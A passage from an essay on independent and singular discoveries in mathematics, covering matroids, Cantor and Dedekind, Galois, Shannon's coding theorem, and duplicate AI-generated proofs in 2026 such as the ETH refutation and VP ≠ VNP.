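| A set with no redundant members | independent set | axial set |
| The size of such a set | rank | dimension number |

The match requires Hales to replace Whitehead's three dimensions with any finite number and to exclude some of Whitehead's examples. Two lines that neither meet nor run parallel span three-dimensional space, so a set of only two elements can have dimension three, which can't happen in a matroid. Even so, many of Whitehead's propositions have close counterparts in matroid theory.

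Hales found no evidence that Whitehead influenced Whitney or Nakasawa. Whitehead taught at Harvard from 1924, lived two floors above the family of Whitney's supervisor, George Birkhoff, and regularly dined with Birkhoff's son Garrett, who published on matroids in 1935. Hales thinks these connections may be only a curiosity. Whitehead's memoir was notoriously hard to read and almost nobody used it, so any influence more likely came through conversation than through the text, but nobody has found a record of such a conversation.

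### Why duplicate definitions are hard to notice

Independent definitions of the same concept are usually harder to find than independent proofs of the same conjecture. A conjecture usually has a name that people can search for, but a new definition has no established name, and two authors will rarely choose the same word. They may also choose different axioms, in which case someone has to prove that the definitions agree.

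The alternative definitions of well-quasi-order are a small example. Many authors define it as an order with no infinite descending sequence and no infinite set of mutually incomparable items. The earlier definition, that every infinite sequence contains an item that is at most some later one, rules out both. To prove the converse, take any infinite sequence and colour each pair of its items red if the earlier item is at most the later one, blue if it is strictly greater and green if the two are incomparable. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite subsequence has all its pairs the same colour. Blue would give an infinite descending sequence and green an infinite set of mutually incomparable items, both of which are excluded, so the colour is red and some item is at most a later one.

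This argument is short but not trivial. Marcone (2017), in *The reverse mathematics of wqos and bqos*, describes a weak system of axioms that roughly corresponds to mathematics that can be done by computation. The equivalence can't be proved in this system. Similarly, Cantor's and Dedekind's constructions of the real numbers may not be equivalent for mathematicians who reject both the axiom of choice and the rule that every statement is either true or false. Whether two people found the same concept can therefore depend on which axioms one accepts.

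People who see both definitions quickly find that they match. Turing needed only a few months to connect his machines with Church's functions. Interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions an all-powerful prover, also had two definitions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff let the checker toss coins in secret, while László Babai made the tosses public. In 1986 Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that both versions can establish the same statements, even though secrecy seems like an advantage. Cook's and Levin's definitions of one problem being no harder than another never matched exactly, though their theorems were plainly about the same thing.

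Hales's theorem came 120 years after Whitehead's theory, which hardly anyone had read. If duplicates in unrelated fields are usually this hard to find, historians' lists must be missing many of them. But hindsight can produce false matches. Someone who already knows matroid theory can repair Whitehead's axioms until they fit, and a generous enough reader could do the same for a memoir that contained much less of the idea.

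Rediscovery is only moderately good evidence that a concept is the right one. It is most convincing when people start from different places and their definitions agree exactly, as Church's and Turing's definitions of computability did. The repeated discovery of well-quasi-orders in different fields was also good evidence that the property deserved a name. When people take their requirements from the same picture, as Cantor and Dedekind did with the number line, their agreement mainly confirms that they described the picture correctly.

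Neglected definitions keep hardly anyone from arriving at the same idea independently, so they give some idea of how long rediscovery takes. Giuseppe Peano defined abstract vector spaces in 1888. According to Nishimura and Kuroda's *A lost mathematician, Takeo Nakasawa* (2009), few people noticed, and later mathematicians, including Ernst Steinitz in 1910, introduced the concept again. That gap was 22 years, compared with 29 between Whitehead and Whitney. These gaps probably understate the typical delay, because a neglected definition that nobody has found again has no gap to measure.

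## Theories with no known second discoverer

Some theories seem to have had only one discoverer, unlike calculus, non-Euclidean geometry and the definition of computability, which each had several. Wikipedia has a long list of multiple discoveries. In 2024, John Wentworth posted a question on LessWrong to try to start the opposite list, of discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

The answers ranged from Pāṇini's grammar of Sanskrit, about 2,500 years ahead of modern linguistics, to general relativity and the stethoscope. Readers ruled out special relativity, which Einstein himself thought was ripe for discovery in 1905, and the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick believed their rivals were at most about a year from finding. The mathematical suggestions included Cantor's set theory, Galois's theory of equations, Shannon's information theory and, from this century,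 logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The first three are old enough for historians to have searched for rival discoverers.

### Cantor and Dedekind

In the usual account, Cantor founded set theory alone with a paper of 1874. In it he proved that the whole numbers can be paired off, with none left over, with the algebraic numbers (the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients), but not with the real numbers. Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off in this way, so there are at least two sizes of infinity.

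The letters between Cantor and Dedekind make it hard to give Cantor all the credit. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity* (2026), Cantor asked Dedekind in November 1873 whether the real numbers can be paired off with the whole numbers. Dedekind couldn't answer, but he sent back a proof that the algebraic numbers can. One way to prove this is to give each polynomial equation with integer coefficients a size, such as its degree plus its coefficients with any minus signs dropped, so that 2*x* − 1 = 0 has size 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Only finitely many equations have any given size, and each has finitely many solutions, so one can list all the solutions by working up from the smallest size.

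On 7 December Cantor sent Dedekind a proof that no list can contain all the real numbers. Dedekind simplified it, and Cantor thought of a similar simplification but did not work out the details. Take any list of real numbers and any interval on the number line. Find the first two listed numbers inside the interval, make them the ends of a smaller interval, and repeat. If fewer than two listed numbers remain inside at some stage, any other point there is missing from the list. If the process never stops, the left-hand ends keep rising towards a limit that lies inside every interval. No listed number can lie inside every interval, because the process would eventually have reached it and made it an end. The limit is therefore missing from the list.

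This argument depends on a number line without gaps, which Cantor and Dedekind had each defined the year before. Cantor wrote up both proofs within a day and submitted them under his own name. Leopold Kronecker, an editor of the journal, disliked both Dedekind and work on infinity, so a joint paper might never have been published. Dedekind later noted privately that his proof about the algebraic numbers and his version of the other proof had been printed "almost word for word".

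Since 1937, historians have had a note recording that Dedekind sent Cantor the proof about the algebraic numbers, and a letter in which Cantor thanked him for his help, but they did not have Dedekind's letters. In 1993 José Ferreirós accused Cantor of publishing Dedekind's work without credit, which other biographers thought too harsh. In 2025 Demian Goos, a mathematician and journalist, found Dedekind's letter of 30 November 1873 in Halle. It contains the proof described in the note.

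The 1874 paper therefore had two contributors, but this doesn't make set theory a multiple, since two people who write to each other every few days aren't independent. Dedekind would probably have developed part of the subject anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dedekind's Contributions to the Foundations of Mathematics* credits him with early work on set theory as well as axioms for the whole numbers. Ernst Zermelo, who later gave set theory its own axioms, called the one about infinite sets "Dedekind's axiom". But Cantor raised the question about the real numbers and found the first proof that settled it. His hierarchy of ever larger infinities is a better candidate for a singleton than set theory as a whole.

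### Galois and the fourteen years

Galois worked on a problem that others had already posed. Formulas existed for solving equations up to degree four, and in 1824 Niels Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Some equations of degree five, such as *x*⁵ = 2, can be solved this way, and the remaining question was which ones.

Galois's answer depends on how one can rearrange an equation's solutions. The equation *x*⁴ − 5*x*² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Most of the 24 ways to rearrange them break some relation between the solutions. Exchanging √2 with √3, for instance, breaks the relation that the square of the first solution is 2. The only four rearrangements that preserve all such relations are swapping the signs of the √2 pair, of the √3 pair, of both or of neither. Galois showed that an equation can be solved in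 terms of roots exactly when the collection of rearrangements that preserve these relations breaks down into steps of a certain simple kind. For a typical equation of degree five, all 120 rearrangements preserve the relations, and that collection doesn't break down into such steps.

Abel was working on the same question when he died in 1829, aged 26. Galois died in 1832, aged 20, leaving papers that Joseph Liouville published in 1846. A Paris magazine had printed an outline of the theory in 1832, but few mathematicians seem to have noticed it. For fourteen years, then, almost nobody knew the theory, and someone else could have discovered it independently.

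Nobody is on record as having independently found Galois's connection between rearranging an equation's roots and solving the equation before his papers were published. Cauchy took the study of permutations further in the 1840s, and Gotthold Eisenstein worked on related questions about whole numbers, but neither found this connection. Progress was quicker after publication, and in 1854 Arthur Cayley gave a general definition of a group.

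Nobody rediscovered Galois's theory in fourteen years, which rules out a very short delay. If other people would have found it after two years on average, the chance of nobody finding it in fourteen would be about 0.1 per cent. With an average of five years the chance would be 6 per cent, and with twenty years 50 per cent. Galois may therefore have been decades ahead, but a delay of ten or fifteen years would also fit. If Abel had lived, he might have been a second discoverer by 1832.

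### The formula that several people found in 1948

*The Times* credited Shannon with having "single-handedly laid down the general rules of modern information theory", and the obituary *Claude Elwood Shannon 1916–2001* (2014) repeated the claim. Historians have since established in unusual detail what others had worked out at the time.

Shannon's best-known formula gives the capacity of a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, in bits per second:

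*C* = *W* × log₂(1 + *P*/*N*).

*W* is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the line carries), *P* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry about 29,900 bits a second.

Engineers already knew part of this. In the 1920s Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley found that the amount of information grows with the bandwidth and with the logarithm of the number of signal levels a receiver can tell apart. But Lundheim points out in *On Shannon and "Shannon's formula"* that neither of them calculated the number of levels from the strength of the noise.

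After the war, several engineers worked out how much information a signal can carry despite noise. If a transmitter can send any voltage from −3 to 3 and noise shifts it by at most 1, the receiver can tell apart the levels −3, −1, 1 and 3. A choice between four levels carries 2 bits. In general, with a signal of at most *A* and noise of at most Δ, the receiver can distinguish 1 + *A*/Δ levels, so each value sent carries log₂(1 + *A*/Δ) bits.

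Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, identified the people who published Shannon's formula or something close to it. Jacques Laplume, a French engineer, published in April 1948, Stanford Goldman in May and C. W. Earp in June. William Tuller also defended an MIT thesis containing a version of it in June. Shannon's paper came out in two parts, in July and October, and André Clavier's appeared in December. Norbert Wiener derived Shannon's own version in his book *Cybernetics* that year. Shannon also acknowledged an H. Sullivan but gave no reference.

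That makes seven others, though not all were independent. Goldman first learned of the formula from Tuller. Clavier and Shannon spoke at the same New York meeting in late 1947, although neither cited the other. Rioul himself has cautioned, in I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology*, that some of the other results were inaccurate or drew on Shannon's earlier work. Tuller has a good claim to independence because he had just completed the basic work for his thesis when he heard in spring 1946 that Shannon's work existed, and he learned the details only in summer 1948. Earp wrote that his paper dated from October 1946. Tuller, Earp, Laplume and Wiener bring the number of independent discoverers besides Shannon to about four.

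It is less clear that they all found the same formula, since the engineers compared voltages and Shannon compared powers. Rioul and Magossi proved that the two versions agree if the noise is equally likely to take any value within its limits. In the example, the four levels have an average power of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and noise spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a power of 1/3, so *P*/*N* is 15. A line carries 2*W* separate values a second, so Shannon's formula allows ½ × log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits for each value, the same answer as counting levels gave.

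The difference in assumptions still matters. If noise never exceeds a fixed limit, the receiver never confuses levels that are far enough apart, and there are no errors to correct. Shannon assumed noise that follows a bell curve and so has no upper limit, which means the receiver can occasionally mistake any level for any other. It is far from obvious that a line with such noise can carry *C* bits a second reliably, and Shannon needed a new theorem to prove it.

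### The theorem that only Shannon found

A line that carries 0s and 1s might flip 11 per cent of them at random. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority reduces the errors to about 3.4 per cent, but at a third of the speed. Further repetition reduces them more, and the speed falls towards zero. Shannon's coding theorem shows that the speed need not fall towards zero. Every channel has a capacity, and at any speed below it one can make errors as rare as one likes. For this line the capacity is half a digit per transmission.

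Shannon encoded long blocks instead of single digits. In a block of *n* digits, the noise will flip about 0.11*n*, and there are roughly 2^(*n*/2) likely patterns of flips. Each transmitted block is therefore likely to arrive as one of about 2^(*n*/2) blocks, out of 2^*n* possible ones. That leaves room for nearly 2^(*n*/2) different messages whose received versions hardly overlap, about as many as *n*/2 digits can express. Shannon proved that blocks picked at random work well on average, so at least one choice of blocks must work well.

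Such a proof doesn't provide a usable code. Engineers first came close to Shannon's limit in 1991, 43 years later.

In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), Pierce, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, writes that communication engineers had a problem but nobody before Shannon had successfully formulated it. Shannon described the message source and the channel separately, gave each a number in the same unit, and proved that comparing the two numbers determines whether reliable transmission is possible.

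Other people had most of the ingredients of information theory. Hartley had used the logarithm to measure information, and Wiener treated communication as a problem in probability and had a general measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. But Wiener didn't connect that measure to the task of sending a message, so he had no theorem about errors. Richard Hamming invented error-correcting codes because relay computers kept making errors, not because of information theory. Lundheim seems right that the time had come for the capacity formula, whereas the general theory was "clearly ahead of time".

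The early reactions to Shannon's work are further evidence that nobody else was close. The mathematician Joseph Doob complained in a review that it was not always clear whether Shannon's "mathematical intentions are honorable". Pierce thought Doob had missed a new field of mathematics, and that Wiener never found out what Shannon had done. Mathematicians only began supplying more rigorous proofs in 1953. If several of them had been about to prove the coding theorem, someone would probably have recognised it sooner.

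It is harder to judge how much later the theorem would have come without Shannon. Engineers took up the capacity formula at once, and by 1949 one of them was calling it "now classical", so others had little time to find the theorem independently. The Soviet engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov had apparently reached one of Shannon's 1949 results earlier, in work that Shannon could not obtain, but he is not known to have had the coding theorem. Soviet engineers could soon read Shannon, so the lack of a known Soviet discovery is little evidence of how long they would have needed without him.

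### Can anyone verify a singleton?

The best reply to Wentworth's question is that we can verify a singleton only if the work was neglected for a long time. But neglected work had little effect, so this reply implies that the discoveries we can be surest were singular made the least difference. By the time Mendel received credit for his laws, for example, other biologists had rediscovered them, so genetics might have developed much as it did if he had never lived.

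Galois theory is a partial exception to the pattern of neglected work being rediscovered. Nobody had rediscovered it in the fourteen years between Galois's death and Liouville's publication of his work, so mathematicians learned it from Galois. A neglected discovery becomes redundant only if someone else makes it before anyone reads the original. However, fourteen years is a short time compared with the thirty-odd years before Mendel's results were rediscovered.

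A discovery can also be influential in one place and unknown in another. One reply to Wentworth gave the example of the round Earth, which Greek philosophers established in the fourth century BC. Chinese scholars still had not discovered it in the sixteenth century, when Jesuit missionaries tried to persuade them of it. If that history is correct, the idea had an enormous effect in Europe, but no one in China discovered it independently for some two thousand years.

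Shannon's case is useful because nobody was neglected or isolated, so historians can at least examine what his nearest rivals had. The engineers of 1948 had a good formula but, as far as their papers show, no plans to look for a theorem about coding.

### Why frameworks may look more singular than they are

The coding theorem and the theory of infinite sizes have no known second discoverers, while dozens of conjectures have two or more. This fits the claim that mathematicians duplicate answers to posed problems more often than frameworks. But some of the difference must come from how people find and record duplicates.

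Identical theorems are easier to recognise than equivalent definitions. The capacity formulas were each a single line and all from the same year, yet Rioul and Magossi still needed a calculation to show when they agree. The equivalence of two whole theories in different notation is much easier to miss.

Publication also prevents independent rediscovery more often when other people would have taken longer to find the result. Suppose that others would take six months on average to find a certain kind of theorem and five years to find a certain kind of framework, and that news of either takes three months to spread. About 39 per cent of the theorems would be rediscovered before the news spread, but only 5 per cent of the frameworks. A historian would record the other 95 per cent of frameworks as having a single discoverer, although others would have found them only about five years later on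 average.

Researchers who have finished their work when someone else publishes the same result can usually still publish their own. In structural biology, Clancy notes, most scientists in this position do so and receive only about 20 per cent fewer citations than those who published first. A mathematician with half of a new theory has much less to show, and will probably learn the published version and start using it.

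Lists also favour famous cases, which can distort the comparison in either direction. People remember races to prove well-known conjectures because they make good stories. Historians also search harder for forerunners of famous results, and few would have tracked down Laplume's note if the formula had been less celebrated. But credit tends to go to famous names. Cantor's first biographers, who were his mathematical disciples, left out Dedekind's part. Textbooks came to call the level-counting formula Hartley's law, although Hartley's paper doesn't contain it, and most accounts stopped mentioning the engineers who had derived it.

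Looking only at theories that few people could read about reduces these biases. Leibniz made his discovery about nine years after Newton, János Bolyai about six years after Gauss, and Whitney and Nakasawa 29 years after Whitehead. Nobody rediscovered Galois's theory for at least fourteen years. These delays are much longer than the days or months that often separate two proofs of a conjecture after a new method appears, but far shorter than centuries. The difference between frameworks and posed problems therefore seems real, but smaller than the number of apparent singletons suggests. It could be larger if many neglected theories are still unknown and so missing from this comparison.

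### Importance visible in advance

Clancy suggests instead that people duplicate work when they can see beforehand that it is important. In structural biology, papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for the rest. That difference could arise after publication, if two papers on one protein draw attention to each other. But Hill and Stein also predicted each protein's citations from facts available before anyone started, such as whether it occurs in humans and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins with higher predictions attracted more teams.

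Patent evidence supports the same conclusion, though Clancy trusts it less. Examiners more often cite a patent to reject a later application when the patent is valuable by other measures, such as whether its owner kept paying the renewal fees.

On this view, a new framework usually has one founder because its importance becomes clear only after someone has built it, whereas famous conjectures get several proofs because everyone can already see that they matter. Cantor told Dedekind that his own question about the real numbers had "a certain theoretical interest", which would have persuaded few people to drop other work for it.

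Clancy's explanation and the one based on posed problems usually lead to the same prediction, because people tend to formulate precise questions about what they think is important. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases where a goal looked important before anyone had a precise question, or where a precise question interested only a few specialists.

| Case | Precise question beforehand? | Visibly important beforehand? | Known discoverers |
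|---|---|---|---|
| Knot polynomial, 1984 | no | yes, once Jones had published | 4 or 5 groups |
| Coding theorem, 1948 | no | yes, as a practical goal | 1 |
| Fiorini and Wilson's colouring conjecture, 1998 | yes | to a few specialists | 1 |
| Sizes of Moufang loops, about 2003 | yes | to a few specialists | at least 3 groups |
| Matroids, 1935 | no | hardly to anyone | 2, or 3 with Whitehead |

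The knot polynomial supports Clancy's view. Nobody had posed the problem, but after Jones's discovery every knot theorist knew where to look. Calculus and non-Euclidean geometry are similar, since both grew out of problems that mathematicians had long considered important, although neither theory was the answer anyone had asked for. The colouring conjecture also supports Clancy, because it was a precise question that interested few mathematicians, and only one proof was found. However, that proof required such specialised training that difficulty alone could explain why nobody else found one.

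The coding theorem is harder for Clancy to explain. Telephone companies and armies had wanted reliable communication over noisy lines for decades and had many capable people working on it, but they had not asked how fast one can send messages almost without error. Clancy could answer that people could see the importance of the goal but not of Shannon's idea. But nobody can see the importance of an idea that nobody has stated, so this reply makes his explanation nearly the same as the other explanation. The Moufang loops also count against his explanation, since three groups answered a precise question that most mathematicians had never heard of. Neither explanation accounts for matroids, which Whitney and Nakasawa defined in the same year although hardly anyone wanted them.

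These judgements rely on hindsight, and five hand-picked cases can't settle the matter. The protein data are far more systematic, but working out a protein's shape is always a posed problem, so the data can show only that importance matters among posed problems. Plausibly, visible importance affects how many people work towards a goal, and a precise question makes them more likely to reach the same result. The engineers of 1948 could see that their topic was important but had no precise question, and most of them stopped at a formula.

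Clancy suggests a study that could test this on a larger scale. It would count how many of the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart. If researchers also recorded which papers answered questions both sides had inherited from before the separation, they could compare posed problems with new frameworks of similar importance.

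## Duplicate proofs found with AI

Everyone who hears of an open problem can now give it to an AI model the same day. In 2026, several pairs of AI proofs appeared within hours of each other. All of these proofs answered problems that had already been posed, as one would expect if people mostly give the models existing questions.

### Many searches that are much alike

Work on a famous problem used to take a mathematician months or years, so most people never tried. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps keep it unsolved. An AI search takes little of the user's time, so people can try one without expecting it to succeed. OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, and Sutherland thought most of it was there to get the model to put in enough effort. The prompt included an instruction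 to divide the work among up to 64 agents, which are copies of the model working in parallel.

The searches also tend to start at the same time, because a better model can suddenly bring a problem within reach. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes giving GPT 5.5 a problem that Yuen's 2016 theorem had left open. The model didn't make much progress, but a month later OpenAI had a proof that began where the 2016 paper stopped. A company may face no competition on such problems while it alone has the stronger model, but once the model goes on sale, every customer can start on them at the same time.

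Copies of one model have learned from the same texts, so they probably succeed and fail on many of the same problems. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that an OpenAI model solved 372 major open problems in one batch, under 10 per cent of those OpenAI gave it. Suppose a team using such a model solves 10 per cent of the problems it tries. If every problem has the same 10 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, two teams that try the same problem will both solve it 1 per cent of the time. If instead the model solves a ninth of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest, a single team still solves 10 per cent, but two teams both succeed 9 per cent of the time.

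| | Same chance on every problem | A ninth nearly always solved, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| One team solves it | 10% | 10% |
| Two teams both solve it | 1% | 9% |
| At least one of ten teams solves it | 65% | 11% |

If successes are concentrated like this, extra teams produce many duplicates and hardly any new theorems. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two columns.

### One talk, one model and two proofs

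Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Unclonable encryption uses this fact to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two parts from which two people could each recover the message once they learned the key. If the message is a single bit, one person can always keep the whole encrypted message and read it while the other guesses, so both are right half the time. Under the strong form of security, no strategy does noticeably better.

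Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord set out the modern framework in 2019. The schemes known before 2026 were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. In July 2026 a speaker at the Simons Institute in Berkeley asked whether a scheme could avoid both defects. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both heard the question there. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and was surprised that it was still open.

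Both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released and which coordinates four agents by default. Ragavan ran it for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it where necessary. After several rounds it produced a proof and a rough draft, which Ragavan tidied up. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) instead ran the model through a system built at UCLA that helps AI models pursue and criticise possible solutions. They credit the model with the construction and the main ideas of the proof.

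Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper to the preprint server arXiv at 10:35 a.m. on 23 July, and Ragavan followed 3 hours and 18 minutes later. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, the two papers prove the same result, for a single bit sent once, and neither team knew of the other. They found out through Yao-Ting Lin, a student of Ananth's and a friend of Ragavan's. Ragavan sent Lin the new proof while Lin was in a meeting with Ananth, hearing about Ananth and Sahai's proof. The teams have since discussed merging their papers.

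The gap was so short partly by luck. Ragavan estimated that the whole effort took about two weeks. If two teams each finished at a random moment in a two-week period, they would finish within 3 hours and 18 minutes of each other only about 2 per cent of the time, and the average gap would be nearly five days. Even five days would be short for a problem that had been open for years. Ananth wasn't surprised by the overlap, since "everybody has access to it".

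Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the scheme somewhere. Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier in the year, so only the proof of the stronger security was new. The model may have worked out the scheme from the question or reproduced something from the literature. Its users couldn't easily tell which, so it is hard to know whether to call this a rediscovery. Broadbent thought the scheme was, in hindsight, an obvious thing to look into, and felt that researchers had handed over the answer "on a silver platter".

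### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI and Anthropic produced the most prominent pairs. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that on 26 October 2026 each company announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the version of the satisfiability problem from Cook's theorem that has three terms in every bracket. Trying every choice of true and false for *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. Better methods take about 2^(*cn*) steps, with *c* smaller than 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this improvement has a limit: for some *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

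Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows only like a fixed power of the formula's size, it is

2^(*O*(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))),

where the *O* hides a constant. The fixed *c* has given way to a fraction that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the fraction is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and doesn't fall to a half until *n* has 78 digits. Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that it beats trying every possibility only for formulas with more than 10^10000 variables.

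The companies' theorems may not be identical. OpenAI's algorithm also handles longer brackets, and it counts the solutions as well as checking whether any exist. In *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, a report in the Russian magazine N+1, Самойлова (2026) mentions the counting only for OpenAI. By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler follow-up proof. These weren't independent, since OpenAI's paper was already public, but they show how quickly experts could use the idea.

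### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November, four weeks later, both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent, which also appears in van der Waerden's conjecture. The determinant is a similar sum of products with minus signs on half the products. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

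The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. For a table with 20 rows, the determinant and the permanent are each defined as a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products, but a standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. His conjecture is about algebraic circuits, which start from the entries of the table and some constants, then add and multiply, and can reuse earlier results. VP is roughly the class of expressions that these circuits can compute with a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such expressions. The permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so the two classes differ exactly when the permanent is not in VP.

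Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that many experts saw this as a step towards the P versus NP question, which remains open. In VP and VNP, the variables can stand for any fraction, for example, not just 0 and 1, so mathematicians can use more of their tools.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports both bounds. Anthropic's model proved that the number of operations grows at least as fast as 2^(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *k*, and OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound is enough, because each eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 2^4096 and we ignore the constants, Anthropic's bound is *n*^16 and OpenAI's is *n*^8.

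The main programme for separating the permanent from the determinant, begun by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni, relied on algebraic geometry. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. It splits the question into two cases using a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a set of numerical measures for comparing many copies of algebraic problems. One case follows from an argument about rank, the number of independent rows in a table. The other uses diagonalisation, which Kleene had tried against Church's definition of computability.

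In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) writes that the two companies' proofs have some similar ideas but differ at key steps. These differences, together with the different exponents, make it unlikely that either proof is a copy of the other, but they don't rule out a shared hint.

### What the companies knew of each other's work

According to 张, Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs about four hours apart in November, with Anthropic first. That is very little time to find such a proof, write it up and put it into a form that a computer can check, so OpenAI probably had most of its proof already. But the time between the releases is weak evidence of the time between the discoveries, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does. One model could have found the proof weeks before the other,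 and the papers might still have appeared on the same day.

In October the order reversed, and Anthropic's paper followed OpenAI's. Voss dates the core discovery to 16 October without clearly attributing it to either company, so there may have been ten days for news to travel. Voss and Самойлова both call the October results independent, but neither explains what the companies had heard about each other.

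Anthropic's paper lists Claude, its model, as the only author. 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) adds that the model found the core algorithm without human intervention. But if people chose the problem and how much computing to use on it, outside information could still have influenced the work. A rumour that a rival's model had disproved the hypothesis would have been a good reason to try, much as Johann Bernoulli's competitors knew from his 1696 announcement that their effort wouldn't be wasted.

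### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In one case, the people involved openly disagree about whether the work was independent. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a prize problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

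The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but they had not published. In Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

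These accounts are partly compatible, because someone can hear that a rival is making progress with a certain method without seeing the rival's work. If that happened here, the model still had to find the proof, but OpenAI might not have searched in that direction, or that week, without Buckmaster. If OpenAI had heard nothing, this was an ordinary race. Leibniz's surviving dated notes let historians settle a similar question about the calculus, but here much of the evidence would be in private conversations and company records.

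In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed on his blog. This stronger result confirms that they had a serious line of work of their own, but it can't show what OpenAI knew in September.

The dispute may lead to more duplicate proofs. Axios points out that researchers now have to ask whether they can safely use a company's tools on unpublished discoveries. If they respond by telling fewer people what they are working on, more rivals will finish the same proofs before hearing about the work.

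### Are two runs of one model independent?

As far as anyone knows, Ragavan's copy of GPT-5.6 and the copy that Ananth and Sahai used did not exchange messages. Each run involves some random choices, so two runs can take different routes. They are independent in the sense that, given the model and the question, success in one doesn't make success in the other more likely. But both runs use the same model, with the same learned information and tendencies, so they differ much less than two mathematicians with the same teacher would.

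The same difficulty arises when models check each other. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that other instances of the models that wrote its formal proof also reviewed it. The proof checker Lean verifies every step mechanically, so it rejects a false step even if all the copies miss it. But checking that the formal statement matches the printed one takes judgement, and a second copy may well repeat the first one's mistake.

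If Ragavan had missed the talk, the encryption result would have appeared at the same time anyway, and without Ananth and Sahai it would have appeared about three hours later. Neither team made much difference to the date, but that doesn't show the result was inevitable. Without the model, Ragavan would have been left with a problem that one attempt had already failed to solve, and without the talk perhaps neither team would have tried it that month. The two proofs are evidence that this model could solve this problem fairly reliably, but the evidence is incomplete because anyone else who gave the model the same question and got nothing useful would have had no paper to publish.

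The pairs of proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative because the companies trained separate models, but the models had learned from much of the same literature and the companies wanted to solve the same famous problems. Two successes are good evidence that the leading AI systems could solve a problem by the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence that people working without AI would have solved it soon.

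A single AI proof can sometimes reveal more about how close people were to a result. Experts who examined the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture found that it used a fairly direct approach with existing tools. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent that time looking for one. They probably hadn't looked because they believed the conjecture. The discovery rate was low because of a lack of attention rather than ability, and it might have stayed low for decades.

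### Whitty's prediction

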